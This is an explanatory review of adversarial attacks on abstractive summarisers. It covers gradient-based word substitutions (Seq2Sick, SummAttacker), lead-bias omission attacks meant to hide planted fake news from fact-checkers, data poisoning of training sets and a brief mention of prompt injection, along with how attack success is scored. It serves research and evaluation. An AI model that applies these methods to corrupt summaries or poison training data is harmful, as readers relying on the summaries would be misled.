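# Adversarial attacks on abstractive summarisation models: what has been shown and how it is measured

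## Summarisation models and what counts as an attack on one

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to produce a shorter version of a document that keeps its main information. An extractive summariser selects sentences from the document and copies them unchanged. It can leave out the main point or take a sentence out of context, but it cannot introduce a date that is not in the document. An abstractive summariser writes new text and can use words that do not appear in the document. This usually makes the summary shorter and easier to read, but the summary may also contain statements that the document does not support.

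An adversarial attack on a summariser is a deliberate change to the document or to the model's training examples that makes the summary worse. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. In text, however, readers generally notice a change to even one word or character, and such a change can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Anyone who claims to have attacked a summariser therefore has to show that the edit did not simply change the document's meaning.

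### Writing a summary token by token

Most models in the attack literature are sequence-to-sequence models, which have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the document as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then recomputes each vector over several layers as a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, an operation known as self-attention. By the last layer, each token's vector carries information about the tokens on both sides of it.

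The decoder produces the summary from left to right. At each step it draws on the encoder's vectors, through a second attention mechanism (cross-attention), and on the summary tokens it has already produced. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the summary, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. For a document $x$ and a summary $y$ of $T$ tokens, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns the probability

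$$P(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial summaries alive and chooses among them at the end.

The terms $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the reason an early mistake matters. Once a token is in the summary, every later token depends on it, and nothing marks it as a mistake. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, print an example. A news sentence reports that ministers from the European Union and its Mediterranean neighbours gathered "here" under heavy security on Monday for an unprecedented conference on economic and political cooperation. From the intact sentence, a summariser wrote that the nations "meet for first-ever conference on cooperation". With one typo in the input ("confecence"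 for "conference"), it wrote that ministers "meet in greece under heavy security". Both summaries reach the word "meet" in much the same way. After "meet for" the natural continuation is an event, whereas after "meet in" it is a place, and the source sentence names no place. Greece appears nowhere in it. (This is a plausible reading of the two outputs, not a measurement of what happened inside the model.)

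The usual training method, teacher forcing, probably makes the problem worse. It trains the decoder to predict each token of a human-written summary from the correct preceding tokens. In use, the decoder continues from its own output, including any errors, and this mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses a result from imitation learning theory to bound the effect. If the model's average error per token is $\epsilon$ when the preceding text is correct, its total excess error over $T$ tokens lies between $T\epsilon$, where mistakes do not compound, and $T^2\epsilon$, the worst case. This range is wide, since for a 50-token summary the upper end is 50 times the lower.

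Researchers disagree about where real models fall in that range. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) concluded that when a translation model works on text unlike its training data, later steps are unlikely to penalise a wrong start. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argued that the problem could be overestimated, because the models it tested often recovered from scrambled beginnings. The closest evidence on summaries comes from *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which found the least faithful material near the end of the summary for most of the models it examined, though not for Mistral 7B. So an early wrong word always changes the probabilities of what follows, but it doesn't necessarily make the rest of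 the summary wrong.

An attacker's single edit can affect the summary in two ways. It changes the encoder's vectors for the edited word and the words around it, and if it changes one summary token, that token then alters the later ones.

### BART, T5, PEGASUS and their successors

Three pre-trained encoder-decoder models recur in the attack studies. Developers first train each model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on pairs of documents and human summaries. The models differ mainly in the first stage of training.

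BART, built at Facebook AI (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *BART*), learns by repairing damaged text. Its developers masked 30% of the tokens in documents, using a single mask symbol for each missing span, and shuffled the sentences. They then trained the large version to reconstruct the originals. Google's T5 (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*) treats every language task as turning input text into output text. A short prefix such as "translate English to German:" specifies the task. Of the three models, only PEGASUS has pre-training designed for summarisation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *PEGASUS*) removed whole sentences from documents and trained the model to write them from the remaining text. They chose the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of the document, as a rough measure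 of importance.

Two news collections supply much of the fine-tuning data. CNN/DailyMail pairs roughly 313,000 articles with the bullet points published alongside them. XSum pairs each of about 227,000 BBC articles with its one-sentence introduction, written by a journalist, which often contains true information missing from the rest of the article. A model trained on such pairs can learn to add information that is not in the article, even without an attack.

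Instruction-following language models now do the same job without task-specific fine-tuning when a user pastes in a document and asks for a summary. These models generally have no separate encoder, and a single stack of layers processes the request, the document and the growing summary as one sequence. The equation above still applies, with $x$ now standing for the request and the document together. Because the document shares a sequence with the user's request, attackers can use prompt injection, which means planting sentences in the document that look like instructions. A BART summariser receives only a document, so its input contains no request for such sentences to compete with.

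### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge, powers and aims. Results from different threat models aren't directly comparable, because an attacker who can inspect a model has a much easier task than one who can't.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to each input word's vector would raise or lower the probability of a given output. A black-box attacker can do neither, but may still be able to submit documents and read the summaries, which is often enough to learn which sentences the summariser uses. White-box access is realistic for a product built on BART, T5 or PEGASUS, since anyone can download those models, though it seems unlikely for a commercial chatbot.

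An attacker may be able to alter a model's input, its training data or both. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, describe one scenario for input and one for training data. In the first, someone plants a fabricated story in several foreign news outlets and words it so that a fact-checking service's automatic summaries leave it out. The fact-checkers therefore never see the claim or debunk it. This attack is black-box, and the attacker edits only the articles. In the second, someone releases a training set that looks legitimate but contains corrupted examples, and waits for developers to use it. Thota and Nilizadeh class this attack, known as data poisoning, as white-box because the attacker fine-tunes a public model to find out which examples are most worth corrupting.

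Aims vary as well. The fake-news scenario is an attempt at omission, where the attacker wants a particular sentence to stay out of the summary. Another attacker may want distortion, say a criticism that comes out as praise. A more exact aim is to make a chosen word appear, such as a brand name or an insult. Or the attacker may not care what goes wrong as long as the summary gets worse, which Michel and colleagues call an untargeted attack. Chen and colleagues write this last aim as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for an edited document $\hat{x}$ that makes the correct summary $y$ as improbable as possible:

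$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; -\log P(y \mid \hat{x}; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{R}(\hat{x}, x) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures how noticeable the edit is, for example by the number of words changed. The attacker's budget is $\epsilon$, which is not the error rate in the earlier bound. An attacker with a different aim would keep the constraint and replace the objective.

### Which edits are fair

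The weak point in that definition is $\mathcal{R}$. A count of changed words limits the size of an edit but not its effect on the meaning. Michel and colleagues give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", which would pass as a small perturbation without a check on meaning. They ask that an attack preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. They developed this criterion for machine translation. For summarisation, it requires that the original correct summary still be correct after the edit.

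The original summary of the sentence about the ministers mentioned a "first-ever conference on cooperation". Misspelling "conference" as "confecence" is a valid attack, since any reader still understands the sentence and the old summary still describes it. If the new summary places the ministers in Greece, the summariser has made an error. Changing "unprecedented" to "annual" also alters only one word, so it counts the same under a limit on changed words, but it makes "first-ever" wrong, and a good summariser should write a different summary. An automatic score such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, could fall in both cases. In the second, the fall might only mean that the summariser correctly reflected the change in meaning.

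This condition is looser than the one for translation, because a summary drops most of what the source contains. If an attacker changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", the translation has to change too, but the summary of the conference never mentioned the day and remains correct. When an attacker adds text, the old summary must also remain complete. It would still be complete after an added sentence about the weather, but it would miss the main news if a new paragraph reported that the talks had collapsed. Poisoning attacks satisfy the condition automatically when the document summarised at the time of use is unaltered.

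Some published edits are harder to judge. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, President Obama asks voters to support "his government's economic policies", and the attack replaces "government" with "party". They present this as a synonym substitution, although a government and a party are different things. In the summariser's new output, Obama urges voters to back "gop economic policies". The GOP is the Republican Party and Obama is a Democrat, so the output is wrong for either version of the sentence. A strict reader could decide that the edit changes the meaning and still count the output as an error. Requiring edits to preserve meaning lets researchers keep the original reference summary as the yardstick instead of writing a new one for every edited document.

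### Faithfulness, truth and omission

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source document, whether or not the source is true, and factually true if it agrees with the world. "Ministers met under heavy security" is faithful to the conference report even if the reporter invented the events. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a detail that is true but unfaithful. One model added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article did not mention it.

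Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but note the lack of consensus. Faithfulness is the more convenient standard for work on attacks because a judge can check the summary against the document alone. It also assigns blame sensibly. If an attacker puts a lie in an article and the summariser repeats it, the summary misleads readers but is faithful, and the fault lies in the article.

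Researchers usually call unfaithful content hallucination and classify it by how it relates to the source. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, as in "the ministers met on Friday" when the report gives the day as Monday. An extrinsic error is a statement that the source does not support, such as "the ministers met in Greece". Maynez and colleagues originally counted any misuse of material from the document as intrinsic, including "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" where the article mentions Khan but does not confirm that he had been mayor. Later work tends to apply the simpler test of contradiction. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* defines intrinsic errors this way for summaries, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the definition to statements that contradict a user's prompt.

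Neither category covers omission. A summary can be faithful and still leave out the sentence that matters most, which is all that whoever planted the fake news story wants. The attacker can exploit lead bias, the tendency of summarisers to draw on the first sentences of a document. If a report on the conference reveals only in its tenth paragraph that the talks failed, a summariser with a strong lead bias will probably produce a summary that mentions the conference but omits the failure. This bias comes largely from training on news articles, which put the most important facts first. Thota and Nilizadeh add that a summariser working from several documents may also draw more on whichever comes first. An attacker who knows this can focus on far fewer words, because changes to the opening sentences are most likely to affect the summary.

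## How the success of an attack is scored

A reader can usually tell at a glance whether one attack worked, but researchers who attack hundreds or thousands of documents need a program to score the results. Most of these programs compare words. Researchers use them to compare summaries, which measures how much damage an edit did, and to compare the edited document with the original, which checks whether the edit was fair.

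Suppose a summariser turns a news report that begins "the court on tuesday rejected an appeal by the mayor" into "court rejects appeal by mayor". After an attack, it might instead write "court accepts appeal by mayor", which reverses the ruling, or "mayor loses challenge before judges", which is still correct. Only the first is a real success for the attacker, but under several common scores, only the second counts as one.

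In the formulas below, $y$ is a human reference summary, $y_M$ is the model's summary of the original document $x$, and $\hat{y}_M$ is its summary of the edited document $\hat{x}$.

### ROUGE and its change under attack

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that two summaries share. If $C_a(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in summary $a$, then the precision and recall of $a$ against another summary $b$ are

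$$P_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(C_a(g), C_b(g))}{\sum_g C_a(g)}, \qquad R_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(C_a(g), C_b(g))}{\sum_g C_b(g)}$$

Papers usually report precision and recall combined as $F_n = 2P_nR_n/(P_n+R_n)$. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of $a$ for precision and by the length of $b$ for recall.

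"Court accepts appeal by mayor" shares four of its five words with the original summary, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.8. It shares two of four word pairs ("appeal by" and "by mayor"), so its ROUGE-2 is 0.5. The longest common subsequence is "court appeal by mayor", which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.8. The correct paraphrase shares only the word "mayor", so it scores 0.2 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and zero on ROUGE-2.

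ROUGE gives every word the same weight. Chen and colleagues report a case in which replacing "attorney" with "barrister" makes a BART summary end in "defense barris" instead of "defense attorneys". The other seven words stay the same, so the ROUGE-1 between the two summaries is 7/8, or about 0.88. A mangled word that most readers could overlook therefore lowers the score almost as much as a reversed court ruling does. Each summary lost one word, and the scores differ only because one summary is longer.

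Researchers usually score an attack by how much average ROUGE falls when the model summarises the edited documents instead of the originals. Thota and Nilizadeh report that deleting characters from important words in the opening sentences cut BART's ROUGE-1 from 0.325 to 0.172 on a collection of news articles, and T5's from 0.41 to 0.21. T5 looks more fragile by absolute fall (0.20 against 0.15), but the two models lost similar shares of their starting scores (49% and 47%). An average also can't show how the damage is spread, since the same fall could come from slight rewording in every summary or from a few ruined ones.

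### The human reference or the model's earlier summary

ROUGE measures a summary's overlap with another text. Thota and Nilizadeh call that text "the original summary", which could mean the human reference or the model's own summary before the attack. They must have used the human reference, because BART scored 0.325 before any edit, whereas a model's earlier summary would score 1 against itself.

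Whether an attacked summary is compared with the reference or with the model's original summary can reverse the result. Suppose a journalist's reference summary is "mayor loses challenge before judges". The model's original summary, "court rejects appeal by mayor", is correct but has a ROUGE-1 of only 0.2 against the reference. After the attack, "court accepts appeal by mayor" also scores 0.2, so by this measure the attack had no effect. If the model instead switches to the journalist's wording, the summary is still correct and its score against the reference rises from 0.2 to 1, but it scores only 0.2 against the model's original summary, which would suggest serious damage.

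Comparing with a human reference measures the right thing, which is whether the summary moved away from a good one. But a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, so a model that words things differently scores low even before the attack, and its score has little room to fall. Comparing with the model's earlier summary needs no human writing and works on any document, but it measures change rather than error. It records damage when an edit turns a wrong summary into a correct one, and full robustness when the model repeats its mistake word for word.

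### Non-overlap and target keywords

Some researchers set a pass mark for each document and report the share of attacks that reach it. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, which presents an attack that uses a model's gradients, define two such criteria. The first is non-overlap with the original output. An attack succeeds if the new summary has a different word from the old one at every position:

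$$\hat{y}_{M,t} \neq y_{M,t} \quad \text{for all } t = 1, \dots, T$$

where $T$ is the length of the original summary. Cheng and colleagues wanted a demanding test, since a criterion that accepts any difference could be met by a change to "the" or "a". Yet because the comparison goes position by position, adding "the" at the front is enough to pass. "The court rejects appeal by mayor" puts "the" where "court" was and "court" where "rejects" was, and so on to the end. Nothing lines up, and the attack counts as a success. The reversed ruling fails the test because four of its words are still in their old places.

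| Summary after the attack | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Non-overlap success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| court accepts appeal by mayor | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | No |
| mayor loses challenge before judges | Yes | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | Yes |
| the court rejects appeal by mayor | Yes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | Yes |

(The ROUGE scores are F-scores against the original summary, "court rejects appeal by mayor".)

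Real attacks can run into the same problem. One of the successful attacks that Cheng and colleagues print is on a report that the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic has ordered most of his army units back to barracks and "may well avoid an attack by the alliance", meaning NATO. The attack replaces "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", and the summary changes from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". No word is in its old place, but the new summary is a fair reading of the second half of the sentence, so the model hasn't clearly made an error. A non-overlap rate is therefore evidence that an attacker can change a summary thoroughly, but somebody has to read the summaries to find out how many are wrong.

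The second criterion is whether every word in a set $K$, chosen by the attacker, appears somewhere in $\hat{y}_M$. The reversed ruling rightly counts as a success when the keyword is "accepts", but the correct paraphrase also counts when the keyword is "loses". Cheng and colleagues drew their keywords at random from the model's vocabulary, excluding words like "a" and "the", so a keyword would seldom have belonged in a correct summary. This makes keyword success better evidence of error than non-overlap.

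How much a keyword attack has achieved depends partly on what the attacker put into the document. In a report that Boris Yeltsin was at home "nursing a respiratory infection", the attacker replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops" to get the words "police arrest" into the summary. The summary became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". Only the arrest is invented, since the edited document mentions police twice. Michel and colleagues suggest that a score for keyword attacks should also take into account whether the keyword is absent from the input. A literal search for "police" would find nothing here because the attacker wrote "cops".

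### Exclusion rate

When the aim is omission, the natural score is the share of documents whose targeted sentences are missing from the summary. Thota and Nilizadeh, who edit the first sentences of news reports and scientific abstracts, call this Percentage Exclusion:

$$E = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m(\hat{y}_{M,i}, \hat{s}_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of document sets, $\hat{s}_i$ is the edited sentences in set $i$, and $m$ is 1 if they are absent from the summary and 0 if they are present. The inclusion rate is $1 - E$. Models omit some sentences even without an attack, so only a rise in $E$ above the baseline is evidence of an effect. In the unedited news collection, BART included the lead sentences 87.4% of the time, so its baseline exclusion rate was 12.6%.

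The formula doesn't define "present", and its meaning isn't obvious for an abstractive summariser. "Court rejects appeal by mayor" reports the first sentence of the example document without containing it, so a search for the exact sentence would count that sentence as excluded. A looser rule could require the summary and the sentence to share enough words. Four of the five words in "court rejects appeal by mayor" occur in "the court on tuesday rejected an appeal by the mayor". The reversed summary also shares four, so any rule based on this count would score the two summaries the same even though they have opposite meanings. The correct paraphrase shares only one word and would probably count as an omission. If the attack misspells words or swaps letters for lookalike characters, an exact search would also count the sentence as dropped when the summariser had only restored the normal spelling.

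The exclusion rate detects omissions, which a check for false statements would miss. In one of Thota and Nilizadeh's examples, from a report on a World Cup host city, the summary after the attack reads well and agrees with the article but omits the main news, a request that residents shower in pairs to save water.

### Checks on the edited document

All of these scores assume that the attacker made a fair edit. The simplest check is to count the changed words. Chen and colleagues allow one changed word in a short news sentence and changes to 5% of the tokens in a full article, or 40 tokens in an 800-token article. This count does not measure whether the edit changed the text's meaning.

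BLEU is a somewhat finer measure of how much text survives. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a way to compare machine translations with human ones. It calculates the share $p_n$ of n-grams in the scored text that also occur in the reference text, for $n$ from 1 to 4. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a program can't score well by repeating one correct word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean and reduces it if the scored text is too short:

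$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the scored text and $r$ that of the reference. Attack researchers put the edited document in place of the translation and the original document in place of the reference. A high BLEU then means a light edit.

If an attacker changes "rejected" to "dismissed" in the ten-word sentence about the mayor, nine of the ten single words still match, as do seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven four-word sequences. With no length penalty, BLEU is 0.66. Changing "rejected" to "accepted" also gives 0.66. Changing "mayor" to "governor" gives 0.88, because a word at the end of a sentence belongs to fewer n-grams, so naming the wrong official scores higher than using a synonym.

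BLEU's reputation comes from evaluating machine translation, which is a different task from scoring attacks. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations by three systems and two people, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of the English-only judges. That correlation was measured across whole systems, where errors on individual sentences can average out. Michel and colleagues tested BLEU on single sentences, comparing original French sentences with edited versions, and found a correlation of only 0.415 with human ratings of similarity.

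Perplexity checks something else, whether the edited text still looks like normal language. A language model assigns each word $w_i$ a probability given the words before it, and the perplexity of an $N$-word text is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Text has a low perplexity when the language model assigns it a high probability. On one set of news sentences, Cheng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 102 for the originals, 114 after non-overlap attacks, 160 after attacks with one keyword and 352 after attacks with two. They concluded that their examples keep the original syntactic structure, which is reasonable for the non-overlap attacks but hard to accept for the two-keyword attacks, where perplexity more than tripled. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that an attack is fair, since changing "the court rejected an appeal"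 to "the court accepted an appeal" reverses the meaning but leaves an equally ordinary phrase.

Other checks are meant to measure meaning more directly. A sentence encoder, such as the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each version of the text into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Unlike BLEU, this score can give credit for a synonym. But encoders learn largely from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "accept" and "reject" occur in similar contexts, so a high cosine doesn't rule out a reversal of meaning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that individual words can have similar vectors without having similar meanings. They therefore ran 500 edited sentences through a sentiment classifier and found that only 2.2% changed category, such as from positive to negative. This is weak evidence that the meaning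 survived. One of their edits changes "asia's leaders" to "lynn's leaders", which makes nonsense of the sentence but has no obvious effect on its sentiment.

Researchers still test the automatic checks against human judgement. Michel and colleagues asked annotators to rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 0 means the meaning is completely different or one sentence is meaningless. At 2 some key information differs, at 3 only the details differ, and at 5 the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed. Two people rated each pair, and when they disagreed, a third decided. Human rating is laborious, and it would be more so for summarisation, where a rater may have to read a whole article twice.

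### Setting output damage against input damage

Michel and colleagues combine the two sides in one framework, which they built and tested on translation. It needs a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the inputs, $s_{src}(x, \hat{x})$, and another for the outputs, $s_{tgt}$. Damage to the output is the relative fall in its similarity to the reference:

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0, \; 1 - \frac{s_{tgt}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{tgt}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

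The attack succeeds if

$$S = s_{src} + d_{tgt} > 1$$

which is the same as $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$. In words, the output must lose a larger share of its meaning than the input did. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using $S$ only when a single number is necessary.

They chose chrF for both similarities. It works like ROUGE but on runs of characters, with more weight on recall. A typo leaves most of a word's characters in place, so chrF gives partial credit where BLEU gives none. In one example, the attack puts typos in three words of a French sentence about reinvesting money in lawsuits. The edited sentence keeps a chrF of 0.8089 with the original, but the English translation shrinks from a clumsy but complete sentence to the words "de plus.", a relative loss of 0.8406. This gives $S = 0.8089 + 0.8406 = 1.65$, a clear success because the output lost much more of its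 similarity (84%) than the input did (19%).

The framework can change which attack looks best. Michel and colleagues let one attack replace three words with anything in the vocabulary and restricted another to swapping letters inside words. Against one French-to-English model, the unrestricted attack did more damage to the output (0.256 against 0.236), so it would look better if only the translations were scored. But it also did more damage to the input, with a source similarity of 0.743 against 0.866. Adding output damage to source similarity gives 0.999 for the unrestricted attack, just short of success, and 1.102 for the letter swaps.

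$S$ is only as reliable as the similarity scores used to compute it. Even chrF, the best of the three automatic scores that Michel and colleagues tested, had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.586 on the French inputs and 0.497 on the English outputs. In another of their examples, typos in "C'était en Juillet 1969" change the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The new translation omits the month, yet $d_{tgt}$ is zero because the reference begins with "This is", which the new translation matches better than the original one did.

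The mayor example has the same problem. Suppose the attacker makes the fair change from "rejected" to "dismissed", and a researcher uses BLEU for the input and ROUGE-1 against the model's earlier summary for the output. If the new summary reverses the ruling, $S = 0.66 + 0.2 = 0.86$, which wrongly counts as a failed attack. If the new summary is the correct paraphrase, $S = 0.66 + 0.8 = 1.46$, which wrongly counts as a success.

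Summarisation adds a difficulty that translation mostly avoids, because the input can be far longer than the output. If the sentence about the mayor opens an 800-word article, changing "rejected" to "accepted" leaves the article's BLEU at about 0.997. A good summariser should now write "court accepts appeal by mayor", which gives a $d_{tgt}$ of 0.2 and an $S$ of about 1.2. The attack would then count as a success even though the model summarised the edited article correctly, which is the mistake the framework is meant to prevent. A human rater who noticed the change would probably give the two articles a 2, for differing in key information. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.4, which lowers $S$ to 0.6, so the attack would correctly count as a failure. For long documents, the criterion therefore needs an input score that responds to meaning. Scores that test facts through entailment, question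 answering or a language model's judgement are attempts to measure meaning on the output side, but they have errors of their own.

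## Word replacements computed from the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient for each input word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the model. This gradient indicates which word changes would make the correct summary less probable. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's parameters so that the correct summary becomes more probable, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes only the input.

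Using the gradient to shift the input slightly is nearly the whole attack on an image model, because the shifted pixels are still valid. With text, a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't match any word, because the vocabulary is a limited set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The attacker has to end up on one of those points. Seq2Sick, by Cheng and colleagues, searches the whole space and returns to a real word after every step. SummAttacker, which Chen and colleagues built five years later, uses the gradient to choose from a short list of plausible replacement words.

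### Seq2Sick's loss functions

Seq2Sick adds a shift $\delta_i$ to the embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ of each of the $N$ input words and looks for the shifts that minimise

$$L(\mathbf{X} + \delta) + \lambda R(\delta)$$

The loss $L$ falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and $R$ measures the size of the edit. A larger $\lambda$ leads to smaller edits and fewer successful attacks.

The loss works on logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives to every word in its vocabulary before it converts them to probabilities. Let $z_t^{(v)}$ be the logit of word $v$ at position $t$ of the summary, and $s_t$ the word that stood there before the attack. For the non-overlap attack, which needs a different word at every position, the loss is

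$$L_{\text{non-overlap}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left\{-\epsilon, \; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{v \neq s_t} z_t^{(v)}\right\}$$

If "rejects" in "court rejects appeal by mayor" has a logit of 7.0 and its closest rival, "accepts", has 5.5, this position adds 1.5 to the loss. If a change to the input then lowers "rejects" to 5.0 and raises "accepts" to 6.0, the difference becomes −1.0, and "rejects" no longer has the highest logit. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, however, the position adds only −0.5 to the loss, because the formula ignores any lead beyond $\epsilon$. Once the rival's lead reaches $\epsilon$, widening it doesn't reduce the loss further, so the search moves on to other positions. A loss with this kind of floor is called a hinge loss.

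For the keyword attack, the keyword may appear anywhere, so the loss looks only at the position where the keyword $k$ is closest to winning:

$$\min_{t} \; \max\left\{-\epsilon, \; \max_{v \neq k} z_t^{(v)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

With several keywords, the attacker adds up one such term for each. But two keywords can require the same position. If "police" and "arrest" each come closest to having the highest logit at the second word of the summary, raising one to the top there displaces the other. Cheng and colleagues call this keyword collision and prevent it with a mask. Once a keyword has the highest logit at some position, the mask sets the loss there to infinity, so the remaining keywords have to go in other positions.

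### Returning to real words

The simplest way to end up with real words would be to let the vectors move freely and then replace each one with the nearest word's vector. Cheng and colleagues tried this with keyword attacks on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news sentences with headlines as summaries, and every attack failed. The best vectors lay between those of real words, and in a space with so many dimensions even the nearest word can be far away, so the final replacement undid the attack.

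Seq2Sick instead makes the replacement during the search. After each gradient step, it moves every shifted vector to the nearest real embedding, an operation called projection, and calculates the next gradient from there.

It also needs a penalty that keeps most words unchanged. The usual choice for $R$, the sum of the squared lengths of the shifts, does the opposite. Moving one word by a distance of 2 costs 4, but moving ten words by 0.2 each costs only 0.4, so the search would spread small shifts over the whole sentence, and most words would then turn into other words. Seq2Sick uses the group lasso, which adds up the lengths without squaring them. Both edits now cost 2. The unsquared penalty also pulls just as hard on a small shift as on a large one, so a shift that contributes little goes all the way to zero and the word stays as it was. ("Group" refers to the numbers in one word's vector,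 which the penalty treats as a unit.)

One problem remained. The search often drifted into regions with few or no words, where projection meant a long jump. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the distance from each shifted vector to its nearest real embedding $\mathbf{w}$. They call it gradient regularisation, although it penalises distance and not gradients. The full problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(\mathbf{X} + \delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathbb{W}} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i + \delta_i - \mathbf{w} \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{x}_i + \delta_i \in \mathbb{W}$$

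where $\mathbb{W}$ is the set of embeddings of real words. Each step needs only one gradient calculation, which covers every word in the sentence at once. Most earlier attacks on text had tried one replacement at a time, which takes longer as the input grows. The slowest part of Seq2Sick is the search for the nearest words.

### How often Seq2Sick succeeded

Cheng and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older kind of sequence-to-sequence model that reads the input one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained it on 380,000 Gigaword pairs, then tested the attack on 1,000 sentences from Gigaword and 1,124 from two standard test sets, DUC2003 and DUC2004. The sentences had 30 to 36 words on average. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the average number of words changed.

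| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlap | 86.0% (2.2) | 85.2% (2.9) | 84.2% (2.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 99.6% (2.3) | 99.6% (2.2) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 87.6% (5.6) | 87.8% (5.1) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 38.3% (9.4) | 37.4% (9.3) |

A single keyword is easier than non-overlap, presumably because the keyword has to be the highest-scoring word at only one position, whereas non-overlap requires a change at every position. The difficulty rises quickly as keywords are added. To place three, the attack changed about 29% of the words in a Gigaword sentence, which is hard to call a small perturbation, and it still failed more often than it succeeded.

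### What the edits did to the meaning

Seq2Sick's objective has no term that directly measures meaning. To preserve meaning, Cheng and colleagues relied on changing few words and choosing replacements close to the original words in embedding space. Their printed examples are more informative about meaning than their sentiment check, in which only 2.2% of the edited sentences changed category.

Three of these examples are non-overlap attacks on summaries. One edit turned "asia's leaders" into "lynn's leaders". The original summary, "asia 's leaders are a man of the world", was already garbled. The new one, "a vision for the world", is vague but no worse, since the sentence is about a prime minister with a bold vision. In the Milosevic example, the new summary was a fair reading of another part of the sentence. Only the third example shows clear damage. The attack changed "flooding on the yangtze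 river remains serious" to "flooding that the yangtze river becomes serious", and the summary changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river". The edited sentence is ungrammatical, but it still describes the flooding as serious and says only that water levels had fallen on parts of the river.

The three keyword examples, which all target the words "police arrest", have a different problem. In one, the attack replaced "north korea is entering its fourth winter" with "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The edited sentence is nonsense, but "police" is a reasonable word for detectives and "arrest" for apprehending someone, so it is hard to say what a better summariser should have written. In another, "congolese rebels" became "nordic detectives" and the summary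 reported that "nordic police arrest" a number of people in Congo. The police come from the edited source, but the summariser added arrests that the source doesn't mention, as it did when the attack put "cops" into the report on Boris Yeltsin's illness.

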